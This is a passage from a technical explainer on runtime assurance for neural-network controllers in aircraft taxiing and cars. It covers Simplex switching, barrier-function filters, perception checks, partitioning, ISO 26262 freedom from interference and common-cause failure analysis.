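Boeing's requirement for TaxiNet was much tighter, at 1.5 metres. Even at 5 metres a second, a 5-degree heading error sustained for 4 seconds produces a drift of 1.7 metres, so no threshold would work, however accurate the position sensor. With a 1-second recovery and a position error of 0.3 metres, the threshold would be about 0.8 metres. Whether a checker can enforce a requirement therefore depends heavily on how good its sensors are and how quickly it responds.

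ASTM describes four possible outcomes. The aircraft may never cross the threshold, in which case the network stays in control. If it does cross, the recovery function may bring it back inside, and the monitor can then return control to the network. The recovery function may instead keep the aircraft between 5.5 and 10 metres without bringing it back, and stay in control. Or the aircraft may pass 10 metres, which counts as a system failure. An aircraft that brakes to a halt at 8 metres is safe but stuck, because braking alone can't return it to the line. To resume taxiing, it needs a second recovery function that steers, or a person.

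### Switching, filtering and shielding

Simplex replaces the main controller's command completely. This is simple to verify, but it can be abrupt, and control may switch rapidly between the two controllers near the threshold. This chattering can wear out equipment. A common remedy is to latch the recovery, so that the backup keeps control until the system meets a separate condition for release. In the centreline example, that might mean coming back within 4 metres rather than 5.5.

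An active set invariance filter changes the main controller's command as little as possible while keeping the system in a safe set. It does this by solving a small optimisation problem at each step. Engineers usually describe the safe set with a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how quickly h may fall, and the limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero.

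The car and the wall show how this works. Its barrier function can be h = 2d − v², which reaches zero exactly when the car can only just stop. If the filter allows h to fall at a rate of no more than h per second, the acceleration u must satisfy

u ≤ h/(2v) − 1

A driver travelling at 4 metres a second may use full acceleration when 16 metres or more from the wall. The filter allows half acceleration at 14 metres and none at 12 metres. It applies half braking at 10 metres and full braking at 8 metres. A switching system that checks ten times a second would permit full acceleration until about 8.8 metres and then brake fully.

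When Hobbs and colleagues simulated this kind of system, both methods kept it within similar regions, though the filter was slightly more conservative. The filter is smoother, but it needs more computing and a more detailed model of how commands affect motion, and engineers must show that a permissible command always exists. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend a backup controller in case the filter finds none.

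In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) used the US military's airworthiness criteria to work out what engineers must show to rely on such a filter around a neural network. Their core argument uses the same step-by-step reasoning as for Simplex. If the aircraft satisfies the barrier functions now, the filter can find a command that satisfies them at the next step. Most of the evidence concerns whether the functions are right, and it includes reviews of the safety limits, checks on the models of the vehicle and its disturbances, the mathematical derivation, and simulations of unusual cases. If there are several barrier functions, the engineers must also show that the filter can satisfy all of them at once.

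Shielding applies the same protection during training. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, which is risky if it controls a real machine. A shield blocks or replaces an unsafe action before the machine carries it out. Another approach is to deduct reward for dangerous actions, but this only discourages them, and it is hard to decide how heavily to weigh safety against performance. Hobbs and colleagues say that how best to include a shield in training is still an open research problem. One difficulty is that a program that never experiences the results of a bad action may not learn to avoid it, and may then depend on the shield when in use.

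### The taxiing demonstrations

Collins Aerospace and three research partners tested a switching system on the centreline task, using Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The work was part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

Besides its three position monitors, Cofer's team built a selector that continually chose the estimate with the highest confidence. It used satellite navigation by default, edge detection if satellite navigation was unavailable or less accurate, and the inertial sensors if neither was available. Inertial position estimates are made by adding up measured accelerations, so their errors grow with time. In terms of the worked example, the permitted region shrinks for as long as the aircraft relies on these estimates.

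A contingency manager then issued one of three commands (normal, slow or halt), taking into account where the aircraft was and where it would come to rest if it stopped. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reach higher confidence. It also reduced unnecessary stops on the runway, which was one of the team's requirements. A separate monitor checked whether the current pictures resembled the network's training data, which helped determine when the network could resume.

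To imitate an unforeseen defect, the team trained the network badly. A network trained only on morning pictures guided the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and one trained only on afternoon pictures guided it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

These runs show that the parts can work together and that the checker doesn't need to identify why the network is wrong, but not how often the checker would fail. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs, missed errors or needless stops, and all the defects he presents come from training at the wrong time of day. None of the runs combines a bad network with a faulty monitor. The team generated the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness, but those proofs don't cover the accuracy of the position estimates these components receive.

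If simple software can estimate the aircraft's position well enough to check the network, it might also be good enough to steer. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements, because the extra parts add cost, can themselves fail and give attackers more to target. Using the network is therefore justified only if it steers more accurately or efficiently than the monitors could. A monitor with an error of 1 metre can check a 10-metre limit, but it would be a poor guide for following the line closely.

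### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over from the pilot, who is the unassured component, when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground.

The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, allowing for its response time, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path reaches a safety buffer above the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground. The designers chose one fixed manoeuvre because they could verify it in advance and pilots would recognise it.

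In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Much of the design work went into keeping the system from intervening too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From their responses, the developers concluded that an intervention would not be a nuisance if it came within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. This leaves a narrow window between too early and too late, in which an aircraft flying at 400 knots covers about 300 metres.

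Hobbs and colleagues report a reliability of 98% for Auto GCAS, which increased test pilots' trust, but they don't specify what counted as a failure, so the figure can't be used as the system's chance of preventing a crash. The 2016 rescue doesn't establish that chance either, because estimating it would require knowing how often the system was needed and didn't work. Auto GCAS also provides limited evidence about learned components, because it guards against one well-defined hazard, using a stored map, and a trained pilot rarely needs it. A defective neural network might trigger its checker far more often, and in situations that the recovery's designers never considered.

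### Where the approach breaks down

Some systems have no safe state within reach. A car or a taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aeroplane in flight can't, so its recovery may have to end in a holding circle. During take-off, the remaining runway eventually becomes too short for braking. An aircraft that stops on the runway won't run off the edge, but it may be in the path of another that is landing. Recoveries can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, a system that handles the most urgent danger first may climb straight across the boundary. A burst tyre or failed brake can also change how the aircraft moves, so that a recovery engineers proved safe no longer works.

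False interventions can themselves cause harm. The developers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, therefore ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". A sudden 5g pull would be dangerous during aerial refuelling, so the system must not activate then. It must also not activate during landing or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation sensor, it might otherwise roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. MCAS caused a similar disaster by acting forcefully on one bad reading.

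False alarms can also do harm indirectly, by leading people to switch a checker off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do this with Auto GCAS. Making a checker less sensitive reduces false alarms but increases the chance that it misses a real emergency. The right balance depends on the system. Lift doors can reopen unnecessarily many times a day because this causes only a short delay, whereas failing to reopen could injure a passenger.

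The limits may also miss a hazard. Rowanhill and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints rule out. In the centreline example, every constraint concerns the aircraft's distance from the line, so the checker would let the network follow the line into a parked fuel truck. Engineers could add a minimum distance from obstacles, but the checker would then need a reliable way to detect a truck, which satellite navigation and a runway map can't provide.

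## Checking what a learned component perceives

Detecting a parked fuel truck is a perception problem, and perception is harder to check than control. Programmers can write "stay within 10 metres of the line" as |p| ≤ 10, where p is the aircraft's position, and test it with one line of code. But they can't write a similar test for "recognise every pedestrian", because they have no specification for a pedestrian, just as Goodloe's developer had none for a hummingbird. A program that could always tell when the network had missed a pedestrian would have to find pedestrians itself, so it could replace the network.

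Even the simple rule needs a value for p. Suppose the aircraft is 9 metres from the line, the network's estimate is 2 metres, and the checker should intervene at 5.5 metres. A checker with its own position sensor would stop the aircraft. A checker that uses the network's estimate would correctly compare 2 with 5.5 and do nothing, because the estimate is wrong.

### Five kinds of check

An input filter checks whether a camera picture resembles the training data before the network processes it, a technique called out-of-distribution detection. The filter typically reduces each picture to a set of numbers, measures how far they lie from those of the training pictures, and rejects the picture if the distance is too great. The runway system that Paul and colleagues analyse has a camera on the nose and one on each wing, each with its own network and filter. When a filter rejects a picture, its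 network produces no estimate. This avoids a possibly wrong estimate, but it helps only if the aircraft can manage without that estimate. Their hazard assessment classes both losing all three estimates and receiving misleading ones as catastrophic.

Filters miss pictures that look familiar but the network gets wrong. Paul and colleagues expect some of these, since no training set covers everything, and rely on the flight management system to catch them. The system receives the three estimates and must announce a failure when all three disagree for 10 consecutive cycles, which takes one second at ten cycles a second but ten seconds at one cycle a second. Read literally, the requirement also lets two networks that make the same mistake prevent the alarm.

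Filters can also reject pictures that the network would have handled well. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu simulated a speck of dirt at different places on the camera lens. In many places it did no harm, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could make the system fail. A filter that rejected every picture with a speck would therefore raise many false alarms.

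A consistency check compares the network's successive estimates and flags changes that the aircraft could not have made. At 5 metres a second, for example, an aircraft can't move 3 metres sideways in a tenth of a second. An estimate that never changes is also suspicious. Designers have to tolerate brief errors, because the steering corrects many of them. One rule in He and colleagues' monitor ignores heading estimates beyond 10 degrees if they last less than 2 seconds, and another could limit such lapses to three in 20 seconds. The check can't detect a steady error, such as always placing the aircraft 1.5 metres too far to the left, because the estimates still change smoothly.

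Comparison with another sensor can catch a steady error. The checker compares the network's estimate with, say, a satellite position, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Suppose the satellite position can be wrong by 1 metre and the network's normal errors reach 0.5 metres. The two can then differ by 1.5 metres when nothing is wrong, so the alarm threshold must be at least 1.5 metres to avoid false alarms. But if the satellite position is wrong by 1 metre in the same direction as the network, the network can be wrong by 2.5 metres without setting off the alarm, which is more than Boeing's 1.5-metre limit. A disagreement between two sensors also doesn't show which one is wrong. And the second sensor can't check some properties at all. Radar, for example, can measure the distance to a stop sign but can't read it.

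A geometric obstacle detector usually uses data from LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. The detector groups neighbouring points that stand above the road and reports an obstacle without identifying it. Engineers can analyse the detector mathematically because it relies on geometry instead of training, but it can miss low objects and can't interpret a red traffic light.

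A second learned model can determine things that no simple program can, such as whether a sign says "stop". It can raise an alarm when its answer differs from the main network's, as in the paired sign classifiers built for level C. Engineers can also train a model on simulated failures to predict when the main network is about to fail. Either kind of model may make the same mistakes as the main network, and both are just as hard to sign off.

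### NASA's monitor for centreline tracking

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center combined several of these checks in a monitor for the centreline network. SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) analyses the network before it goes into service, and R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) monitors it in operation.

SYSAI runs a flight simulator repeatedly, varying the aircraft's starting position, its heading, the time of day or the state of the camera. It fits a statistical model that predicts how far the aircraft will stray under each set of conditions. It then concentrates further runs near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, where another result is most useful. Many of the limits that R2U2 enforces come from these boundaries. For example, SYSAI estimates which starting positions and headings keep the aircraft within 40 feet (about 12 metres) of the line,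 and R2U2 checks that the aircraft starts inside that region.

The version of R2U2 that He and Schumann describe reads its signals once a second and tests them against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. The table gives some of the rules.

| Rule | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| Near the edge of the runway, the aircraft must not keep heading outwards for long (10 seconds in one example) | The network's estimates |
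| The estimates must change over time but not jump about | The network's estimates |
| At the start, the estimates must roughly match the known position and heading | The network and the navigation system |
| The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. | The aircraft's clock |
| The picture must not be too dark, too bright or too blurred | The camera picture |
| Control must not switch back and forth too often | The monitor's own record |

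The monitor can switch between the two flawed networks that He and Schumann examined. One is slightly biased when the aircraft is left of the line, and the other makes large errors when it is far to the right, so the rules select whichever does better on the aircraft's side. If neither is suitable, the monitor can switch to a fallback. He and colleagues suggest dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, or stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

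Unlike ASTM's design, this one may pass control to another unassured network, and the evidence for trusting that network comes from simulation. The monitor also relies on a network's estimate of sideways position when choosing a network, so it may choose the wrong one if the active network places the aircraft on the wrong side of the line. The navigation system provides a comparison at the start, but during the run the published rules for sideways position use the network's own estimates.

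The clearest results concern light. The network studied by He and colleagues was trained only on pictures taken around 9 a.m. With a 40-foot limit, its success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier pictures were darker, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow lay across the runway. He and Schumann report that performance declines after 2 p.m., but their rule allows operation until 2:30, so the monitor may permit half an hour of declining performance.

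In the dirt tests, one network performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the picture, while the other was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. Switching between them can therefore help. A simple program decides when to switch by locating the obstruction, comparing its position with a map of the risky areas from SYSAI, and calculating a risk score. Temporal rules then discard brief obstructions, and the monitor is meant to recognise darkness so that it doesn't mistake nightfall for dirt.

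These results show where the networks fail and how engineers can turn that knowledge into rules. But He and Schumann do not report how often the monitor misses a dangerous error or raises a false alarm.

### Perception Simplex

Perception Simplex applies Sha's idea to obstacle detection in cars. A learned system drives the car, while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with LiDAR and a conventional clustering program. If the learned system misses an obstacle that matters, the safety layer brakes the car to a halt. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes this earlier design and extends it.

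The safety layer is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the scanner and the program. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, an obstacle 0.6 metres tall is certain to register within 40 metres. If the scanner takes two measurements a second, as in Bansal and colleagues' simulations, up to half a second can pass before the next one. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared could stop in time from about 64 kilometres an hour. For an obstacle 0.3 metres tall, the guaranteed distance falls to 10 metres and the safe speed to about 28 kilometres an hour. Someone therefore has to decide how small an obstacle the car must avoid.

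The guarantee assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car. It does not cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, and Bansal and colleagues regard crossing traffic as an open problem. Perception Simplex replaces the requirement "recognise every pedestrian" with a narrower one that engineers can analyse, "stop for any stationary object above a certain height".

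The safety layer's main practical weakness is that it can stop the car needlessly. It has no lane information, so it may stop for an obstacle in the next lane. The learned system estimates the lane boundaries, but according to Bansal and colleagues, certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using such unverified information.

### Letting the checker use the network's output

Synergistic Simplex, which the group published in May 2026, relaxes this prohibition. The safety layer uses the network's lane boundaries to judge how much an obstacle matters. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores those farther away.

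To find out when this is safe, Bansal and colleagues draw the driving system as a diagram in which arrows show how a fault in one function can affect another. They assume that the diagram has no loops and that every path ends at one final function, such as the planner. Whether the safety layer may use an output depends on where it comes from:

- **Independent functions:** the safety layer may use an output if no path connects it with the network's obstacle detector in either direction. In their system, lane detection meets this condition.
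- **Upstream functions:** it may not use an output that feeds the obstacle detector, such as a processed picture, because one fault could then mislead both the obstacle detector and the safety layer.
- **Downstream functions:** it may not use an output that depends on the obstacle detector, because this would create a loop that their proof doesn't cover.

Under these conditions, they prove that a missed obstacle alone can't cause an unsafe decision if lane detection is correct. They defend this assumption by comparing lane detection to the brakes. Perception Simplex already assumes that the brakes work, and a car that misjudges its lane is in danger whether or not the safety layer uses the lane estimate.

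The proof shows that the original guarantee still holds, but the overall risk can rise. Suppose the network misses a stationary car ahead and misplaces the lane boundary, so the car appears to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, but Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle and might hit the car. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the extra risk and calculate it for when both functions fail. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error corrupts the final decision, f₂ the chance that an obstacle error does, and f₃ the chance that a lane error corrupts the safety layer. The right-hand column uses hypothetical values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4.

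| System | Chance of an unsafe decision when both functions fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 60% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 36% |

How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together. The diagram may show no path between lane detection and obstacle detection, but both use the same camera and laser data, so glare or heavy rain could affect both at once. The proof gives no estimate of how often that happens.

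When the learned system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the limits the action would break and requests another. The safety layer brakes only if the new proposal is also unsafe. This design is safe if the safety layer never approves an unsafe action and always has a safe one available.

### Measured misses and false alarms

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in a driving simulator, running each combination of system and scenario ten times. To simulate the learned system failing to detect an obstacle, they recorded its actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. A run ended when the safety layer stopped the car.

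| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Lane information reduced the number of stops for an obstacle in the next lane from nine in ten runs to three. Bansal and colleagues attribute the remaining stops to lane estimates that put the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane. They tested the request for a new plan in a different simulator because the first learned system couldn't accept limits from outside. The car completed 29 of 39 runs there, whereas in the first simulator every run with an obstacle in the car's lane had ended in a stop or a collision.

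The reduction in needless stops is large, but the tests provide much less evidence about missed obstacles. Even if the safety layer missed one obstacle in ten, there would be about a 35% chance of ten independent runs all passing. The runs took place in clear daylight without other traffic, and Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lane detection throughout. The researchers therefore measured the benefit of using the network's output but did not test the situation in which it adds risk.

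The two Simplex designs also share the same laser detector, so the experiment doesn't show how an input filter or a second network would compare on the same faults. Such a comparison would need separate results for different conditions. For example, a checker might miss 1% of errors in dry weather and 30% in rain. If 5% of errors occurred in rain, its overall miss rate would be about 2.5%, far below its rate in rain. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method for learned components that keeps a separate record of successes and failures for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and weights each record by how often those conditions occur. Engineers could keep records for checkers in the same way.

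### When two situations look alike

A better checker can reduce both misses and false alarms, but only as far as its observations allow. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) derive this limit, which holds for any checker. The paper is mainly about when engineers can replace a model without redoing the safety argument. It is a September 2026 preprint marked as a draft, but the proof of the limit takes only a few lines, so readers can check it themselves.

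Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at dusk and its camera shows a dark patch ahead. The patch may be a shadow, in which case the aircraft can safely continue, or it may be a sheet of metal, in which case it can't. The limit is

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- **ᾱ** is the highest allowed chance that the checker permits any unsafe action when the patch is metal.
- **β** is the highest allowed chance that the checker refuses to let the aircraft continue when the patch is a shadow.
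- **δ** measures how well the checker's observations distinguish the two situations. It is the largest difference between them in the probability of any observation or group of observations. It is 0 if shadow and metal produce the same observations equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same observation.

When the patch is metal, continuing is unsafe, so the checker may permit it with probability at most ᾱ. The checker's decision depends only on its observations and perhaps a random choice, so the probability of permission can differ between the two situations by at most δ. When the patch is a shadow, the checker therefore permits the aircraft to continue with probability at most ᾱ + δ. A useful checker must permit this with probability at least 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ ᾱ + δ, which rearranges to the limit.

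Suppose the checker looks for a sharp edge around the patch. It finds one around 40% of shadows and 70% of metal sheets, so δ is 0.3. If it lets the aircraft continue whenever it finds no edge, it wrongly gives permission for 30% of metal sheets and wrongly refuses it for 40% of shadows. These two error rates and δ add up to exactly 1, so no checker with these observations can reduce one error rate without increasing the other.

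Now suppose the designers allow the checker to permit only 1% of metal sheets. The limit then requires it to refuse at least 69% of shadows, since 1 − 0.01 − 0.3 = 0.69. The actual figure is 98%. Because 30% of metal sheets show no edge, the checker can let the aircraft continue in only one in thirty of the cases without an edge, and so it permits only 2% of shadows. The limit is a minimum, and with a particular sensor the checker may have to refuse more.

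Repeating the same observation may not help much. A second, independent look for an edge raises δ only from 0.3 to 0.33. A different sensor can help far more. If radar receives a strong echo from 98% of metal sheets and 1% of shadows, a checker that stops for strong echoes misses 2% of the sheets and stops needlessly for 1% of the shadows.

Wan and colleagues stress that a system can still be safe when its sensors can't resolve the ambiguity. Designers may be able to rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example by having staff clear the runway before the aircraft enters. The checker can also restrict the aircraft to actions that are safe in both situations, such as steering around the patch. If no such action exists, the checker has to hand control to the recovery function, even though the patch may only be a shadow.

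## Separating the checker from the model's runtime

A checker with good sensors is useless if the fault that causes the network's error also stops the checker. How easily that can happen depends on what the two share, which ranges from a single program to only the runway.

### Degrees of separation

In the weakest arrangement, the checker is a few lines of code in the same program as the network. Each arrangement in the table adds to the separation of the one above it.

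| Separation | Faults it stops | Faults that pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Same process (one running program) | Implausible estimates, while the program keeps running | Crashes, endless loops, and stray writes that change the checker's data |
| Separate process | Crashes, endless loops and most stray writes in the network's program | Heavy use of the processor or memory by the network; an operating-system crash |
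| Protected partition | The network exceeding its share of time or memory | A fault in the processor or in the software that enforces the partitions |
| Separate processor | A failure of the network's processor or operating system | Loss of a shared power supply; a frozen shared camera |
| Separate power and sensors | A power cut or broken camera on the network's side | A mistake that both designs contain |
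| Separate development team and method | Many mistakes that only one team makes | A wrong requirement that both teams received; conditions that are hard for both designs |

A stray write is a programming error that puts data in the wrong place in memory. If the checker and the network share a process, a stray write could change the checker's threshold from 5.5 metres to 55, and the checker would keep running normally while the aircraft left the runway. Running the checker in a separate process prevents this because each process has its own memory, but the two programs still compete for processor time. If the network suddenly uses more, the checker may run too late for braking to work.

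The last row concerns people and methods rather than equipment, so engineers can combine it with any of the others. For example, a different team could write a checker that runs inside the network's process.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, set several conditions for relying on a monitor. One is that no failure of the learned function can make the monitor fail, which they think engineers can achieve in principle through independence, partitioning or isolation. Another is that the monitor correctly detects every failure of the learned function in all operating conditions. Separation doesn't ensure this, and they find it unclear whether it is feasible.

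Engineers also have to decide whether the checker should share the code that prepares the network's input. Before a camera picture reaches the network, ordinary code crops it, rescales it and adjusts its brightness. Suppose the checker receives the same prepared picture, and this code repeats the last picture whenever the camera misses one. If the camera stops while the aircraft is on the line, the network and the checker will both keep receiving a picture that shows it there, even if it drifts off. Fenn and colleagues point out that shared code therefore needs the same assurance level as the checker. Alternatively, engineers can send the checker the raw picture, so that only the network depends on the preparation code.

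### Partitions in aircraft computers

Older aircraft usually had a separate computer for each function. Many newer ones use integrated modular avionics, in which several functions share a computer and partitions keep them apart. The ARINC 653 standard specifies how programs on such a computer use its operating system, and DO-297 gives guidance on developing the whole platform and getting it approved.

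Time partitioning gives each program a fixed slot in a repeating schedule. In a 100-millisecond cycle, for example, the network might have the first 60 milliseconds, the checker the next 20 and other software the last 20. If the network is still calculating after 60 milliseconds, the operating system suspends it and starts the checker on time. This wastes some capacity, because the checker's slot has to cover its slowest possible run even if it usually finishes early.

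The operating system gives each partition its own region of memory. If a partition tries to write outside its region, a circuit in the processor blocks the write, and the operating system can restart that partition while the others continue. Partitions exchange data only through ports that the system's integrator sets up in advance. One kind of port holds only the latest message and indicates whether it is too old, so the checker can tell when the network has stopped producing estimates.

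DO-297 divides responsibility between the platform's supplier, the developers of each application and the integrator who combines them. If the partitions are sound, the developers can change the network without retesting all the other software. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues note in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* that a monitor must meet the highest assurance level required of the function it protects. DO-178C also requires the software that enforces the partitions to be developed at least as rigorously as the most critical program it separates, so a level A checker needs a level A operating system beneath it.

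Neural networks make partitioning harder because they need so much computing. On a multicore processor, the network and the checker may run at the same time on different cores but share the connection to memory. A network that constantly fetches millions of weights can slow the checker without accessing the checker's data. Networks also often run on graphics processors, which can read and write memory directly. The main processor's protection circuit doesn't cover those accesses, so the graphics processor needs its own memory protection.

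### Freedom from interference in cars

The corresponding idea in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, is freedom from interference. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, quotes the standard's definition as "absence of cascading failures between two or more elements" that could violate a safety requirement. A cascading failure starts in one element and causes another to fail.

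The word "between" doesn't specify a direction, but the standard's diagrams, reproduced in TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), show interference running one way. The checker is free from interference by the network if no network failure can make the checker fail. The safety argument doesn't depend on protecting the network from the checker, although a faulty checker that keeps stopping the car is a nuisance and sometimes dangerous.

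ISO 26262 distinguishes three types of interference, which could affect the centreline checker as follows:

- **Timing and execution:** the network occupies the processor for too long, or locks a resource that the checker is waiting for.
- **Memory:** the network's program overwrites the checker's threshold or its record of the aircraft's position.
- **Exchange of information:** an estimate reaches the checker late, corrupted, twice or not at all. Engineers commonly number the messages and add a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, so that the checker can detect these faults.

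Without this protection, developers would have to build all the software on the computer to the highest safety level that any part of it needs. Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* explains that ISO 26262 permits partitioning so that they can avoid this. It also warns that two components of the same level can interfere with each other, so developers still need to check for interference even if they build everything to a high level.

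A component can avoid interfering with other software even if nobody can show that its outputs are correct. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, uses the term "silent software" for code that doesn't interfere with other software's memory, for instance because it checks every index before using it. Without understanding the weights, developers could show this for the routine that runs a neural network, because that routine is conventional code. Doing so would not show whether the network can find the centreline.

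Freedom from interference also does not rule out common-cause failures, in which one event affects several elements. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* divides dependent failures into these and cascading failures. Two copies of a network in perfect partitions are free from interference, but they still misread the same night picture. ISO 26262 uses "independence" for the stronger property, which excludes both kinds of dependent failure.

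### Three levels of engine monitoring

Carmakers already use a partly separated checker in ordinary engine control. In a modern car, a computer reads the accelerator pedal and decides how much torque the engine should produce, so a software fault could make the car accelerate by itself. A working group of German carmakers standardised a defence against this called the E-Gas monitoring concept, which has three levels.

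Level 1 is the normal engine-control software. It works out the torque the driver wants, sets the throttle and fuel, and checks its own sensors. Level 2 runs on the same processor but uses separate, simpler calculations. It estimates the highest torque allowed for the pedal position and compares this with the torque the engine is producing. If the limit is 60 newton-metres and the engine is producing 200, level 2 cuts the power.

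Level 2 can't be relied on if the processor is malfunctioning. Level 3 therefore includes a second chip, which repeatedly sends the main processor test questions. To answer them, the processor has to run calculations that exercise the circuits and program steps level 2 depends on. If it gives too many wrong or mistimed answers, the second chip switches off the throttle's drive circuit, and a spring returns the throttle to an almost closed position. The main processor also occasionally gives a wrong answer on purpose, to confirm that the second chip detects it.

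The design is simple because the second chip only has to check that the processor running the torque check still works, which requires no model of the engine. Carmakers could use the same layout with a learned component at level 1, but level 2 would then need a limit that it can calculate without that component. Level 2 can calculate a torque limit from the pedal, but the limit for an aircraft on a runway depends on the aircraft's position, which can't be read from a pedal or lever.

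### No route around the checker

E-Gas works only because the second chip can cut the throttle's power whatever the main processor commands. Under the general no-bypass rule, every command must pass the checker before it reaches the actuator, the device that moves the steering or brakes. The learned component must have no other route to the actuator and no way to change the checker.

Computer security has a similar rule. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson proposed that the mechanism controlling access to data should check every request, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

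Designers can break the rule without noticing. For example, the network's computer, the checker and the steering actuator might share a data bus, a set of wires on which each device receives every other device's messages. The designers intend the network to send its commands to the checker, which forwards the safe ones to the actuator. But on the CAN bus used in most cars, messages carry no proof of which device sent them, so a fault in the network's computer could produce a message that the actuator accepts as coming from the checker. Engineers can prevent this by connecting the actuator only to the checker, or by adding a cryptographic code to each approved command that the network's computer can't produce.

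A fault on the network's computer can also disable the checker if that computer can write to the file that holds the 5.5-metre threshold, install software on the checker, restart it, or send any signal that turns it off during maintenance. Designers therefore have to trace everything that can alter the checker, as well as every path to the actuator.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the checker stops responding. If the actuator accepts commands unless the checker rejects them, a crashed checker will let every command through. If it accepts only commands the checker has approved, a crash will block all commands, and the actuator or a separate backup must then stop the aircraft.

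### A common-cause analysis of the centreline system

A checker that the network can't bypass may still fail at the same moment as the network. Engineers look for ways this could happen using what the car industry calls dependent failure analysis. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, this analysis is meant to identify single events or causes that could defeat a required independence or freedom from interference.

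Suppose the centreline checker has its own processor. It finds the line by running edge detection on images from the network's camera, and it compares the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the runway. Its developers fitted its input filter to the network's training images. The checker and the network use the same clock.

| What they share | How one cause defeats both | Does a separate computer help? |
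|---|---|---|
| Camera | A shadow resembles the centreline | No; a second camera would help if the first broke, but it could record the same shadow |
| Clock | The clock stops, so old data appear current | Yes, if the computer has its own clock |
| Map | The map puts the centreline in the wrong place | Only if one stored copy is corrupt; not if the survey was wrong |
| Training data | The pictures have wrong labels or omit a condition | No |
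| Misunderstood requirement | Both teams enforce the wrong limit | No |

The clock is easy to overlook. Between satellite readings, the checker might update its estimate of the aircraft's position by multiplying the aircraft's speed by the elapsed time. If the clock stops, the elapsed time is always zero, so the estimated position never changes and no message from the network ever appears late.

A map error can reach the network even if the network never uses a map. If a surveyor records the centreline 2 metres too far to the left, and the developers use this map to label their training pictures, the network learns to guide the aircraft 2 metres to the left of the painted line. The checker uses the same map, so it calculates that the aircraft is exactly on the centreline.

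Separate hardware can't correct bad training data, because moving a network to another board changes neither its weights nor the picture it receives. The input filter can't detect wrong labels either, since it checks only whether a picture looks familiar. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) contrast rain with missing training data. Rain makes several sensors less accurate, but their errors are unlikely to agree, so comparing the sensors will probably reveal them. But if an object never appeared in the training data, the sensors may all miss it consistently.

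A misunderstood requirement is just as portable. Suppose the rule says that the aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and its author meant the main wheels, which on this aircraft are 6 metres behind the nose. Both teams take it to mean the nose. If the nose is 1.2 metres to the left of the line and points 10 degrees back towards it, the wheels are further out:

1.2 + 6 · sin(10°) ≈ 2.2 metres

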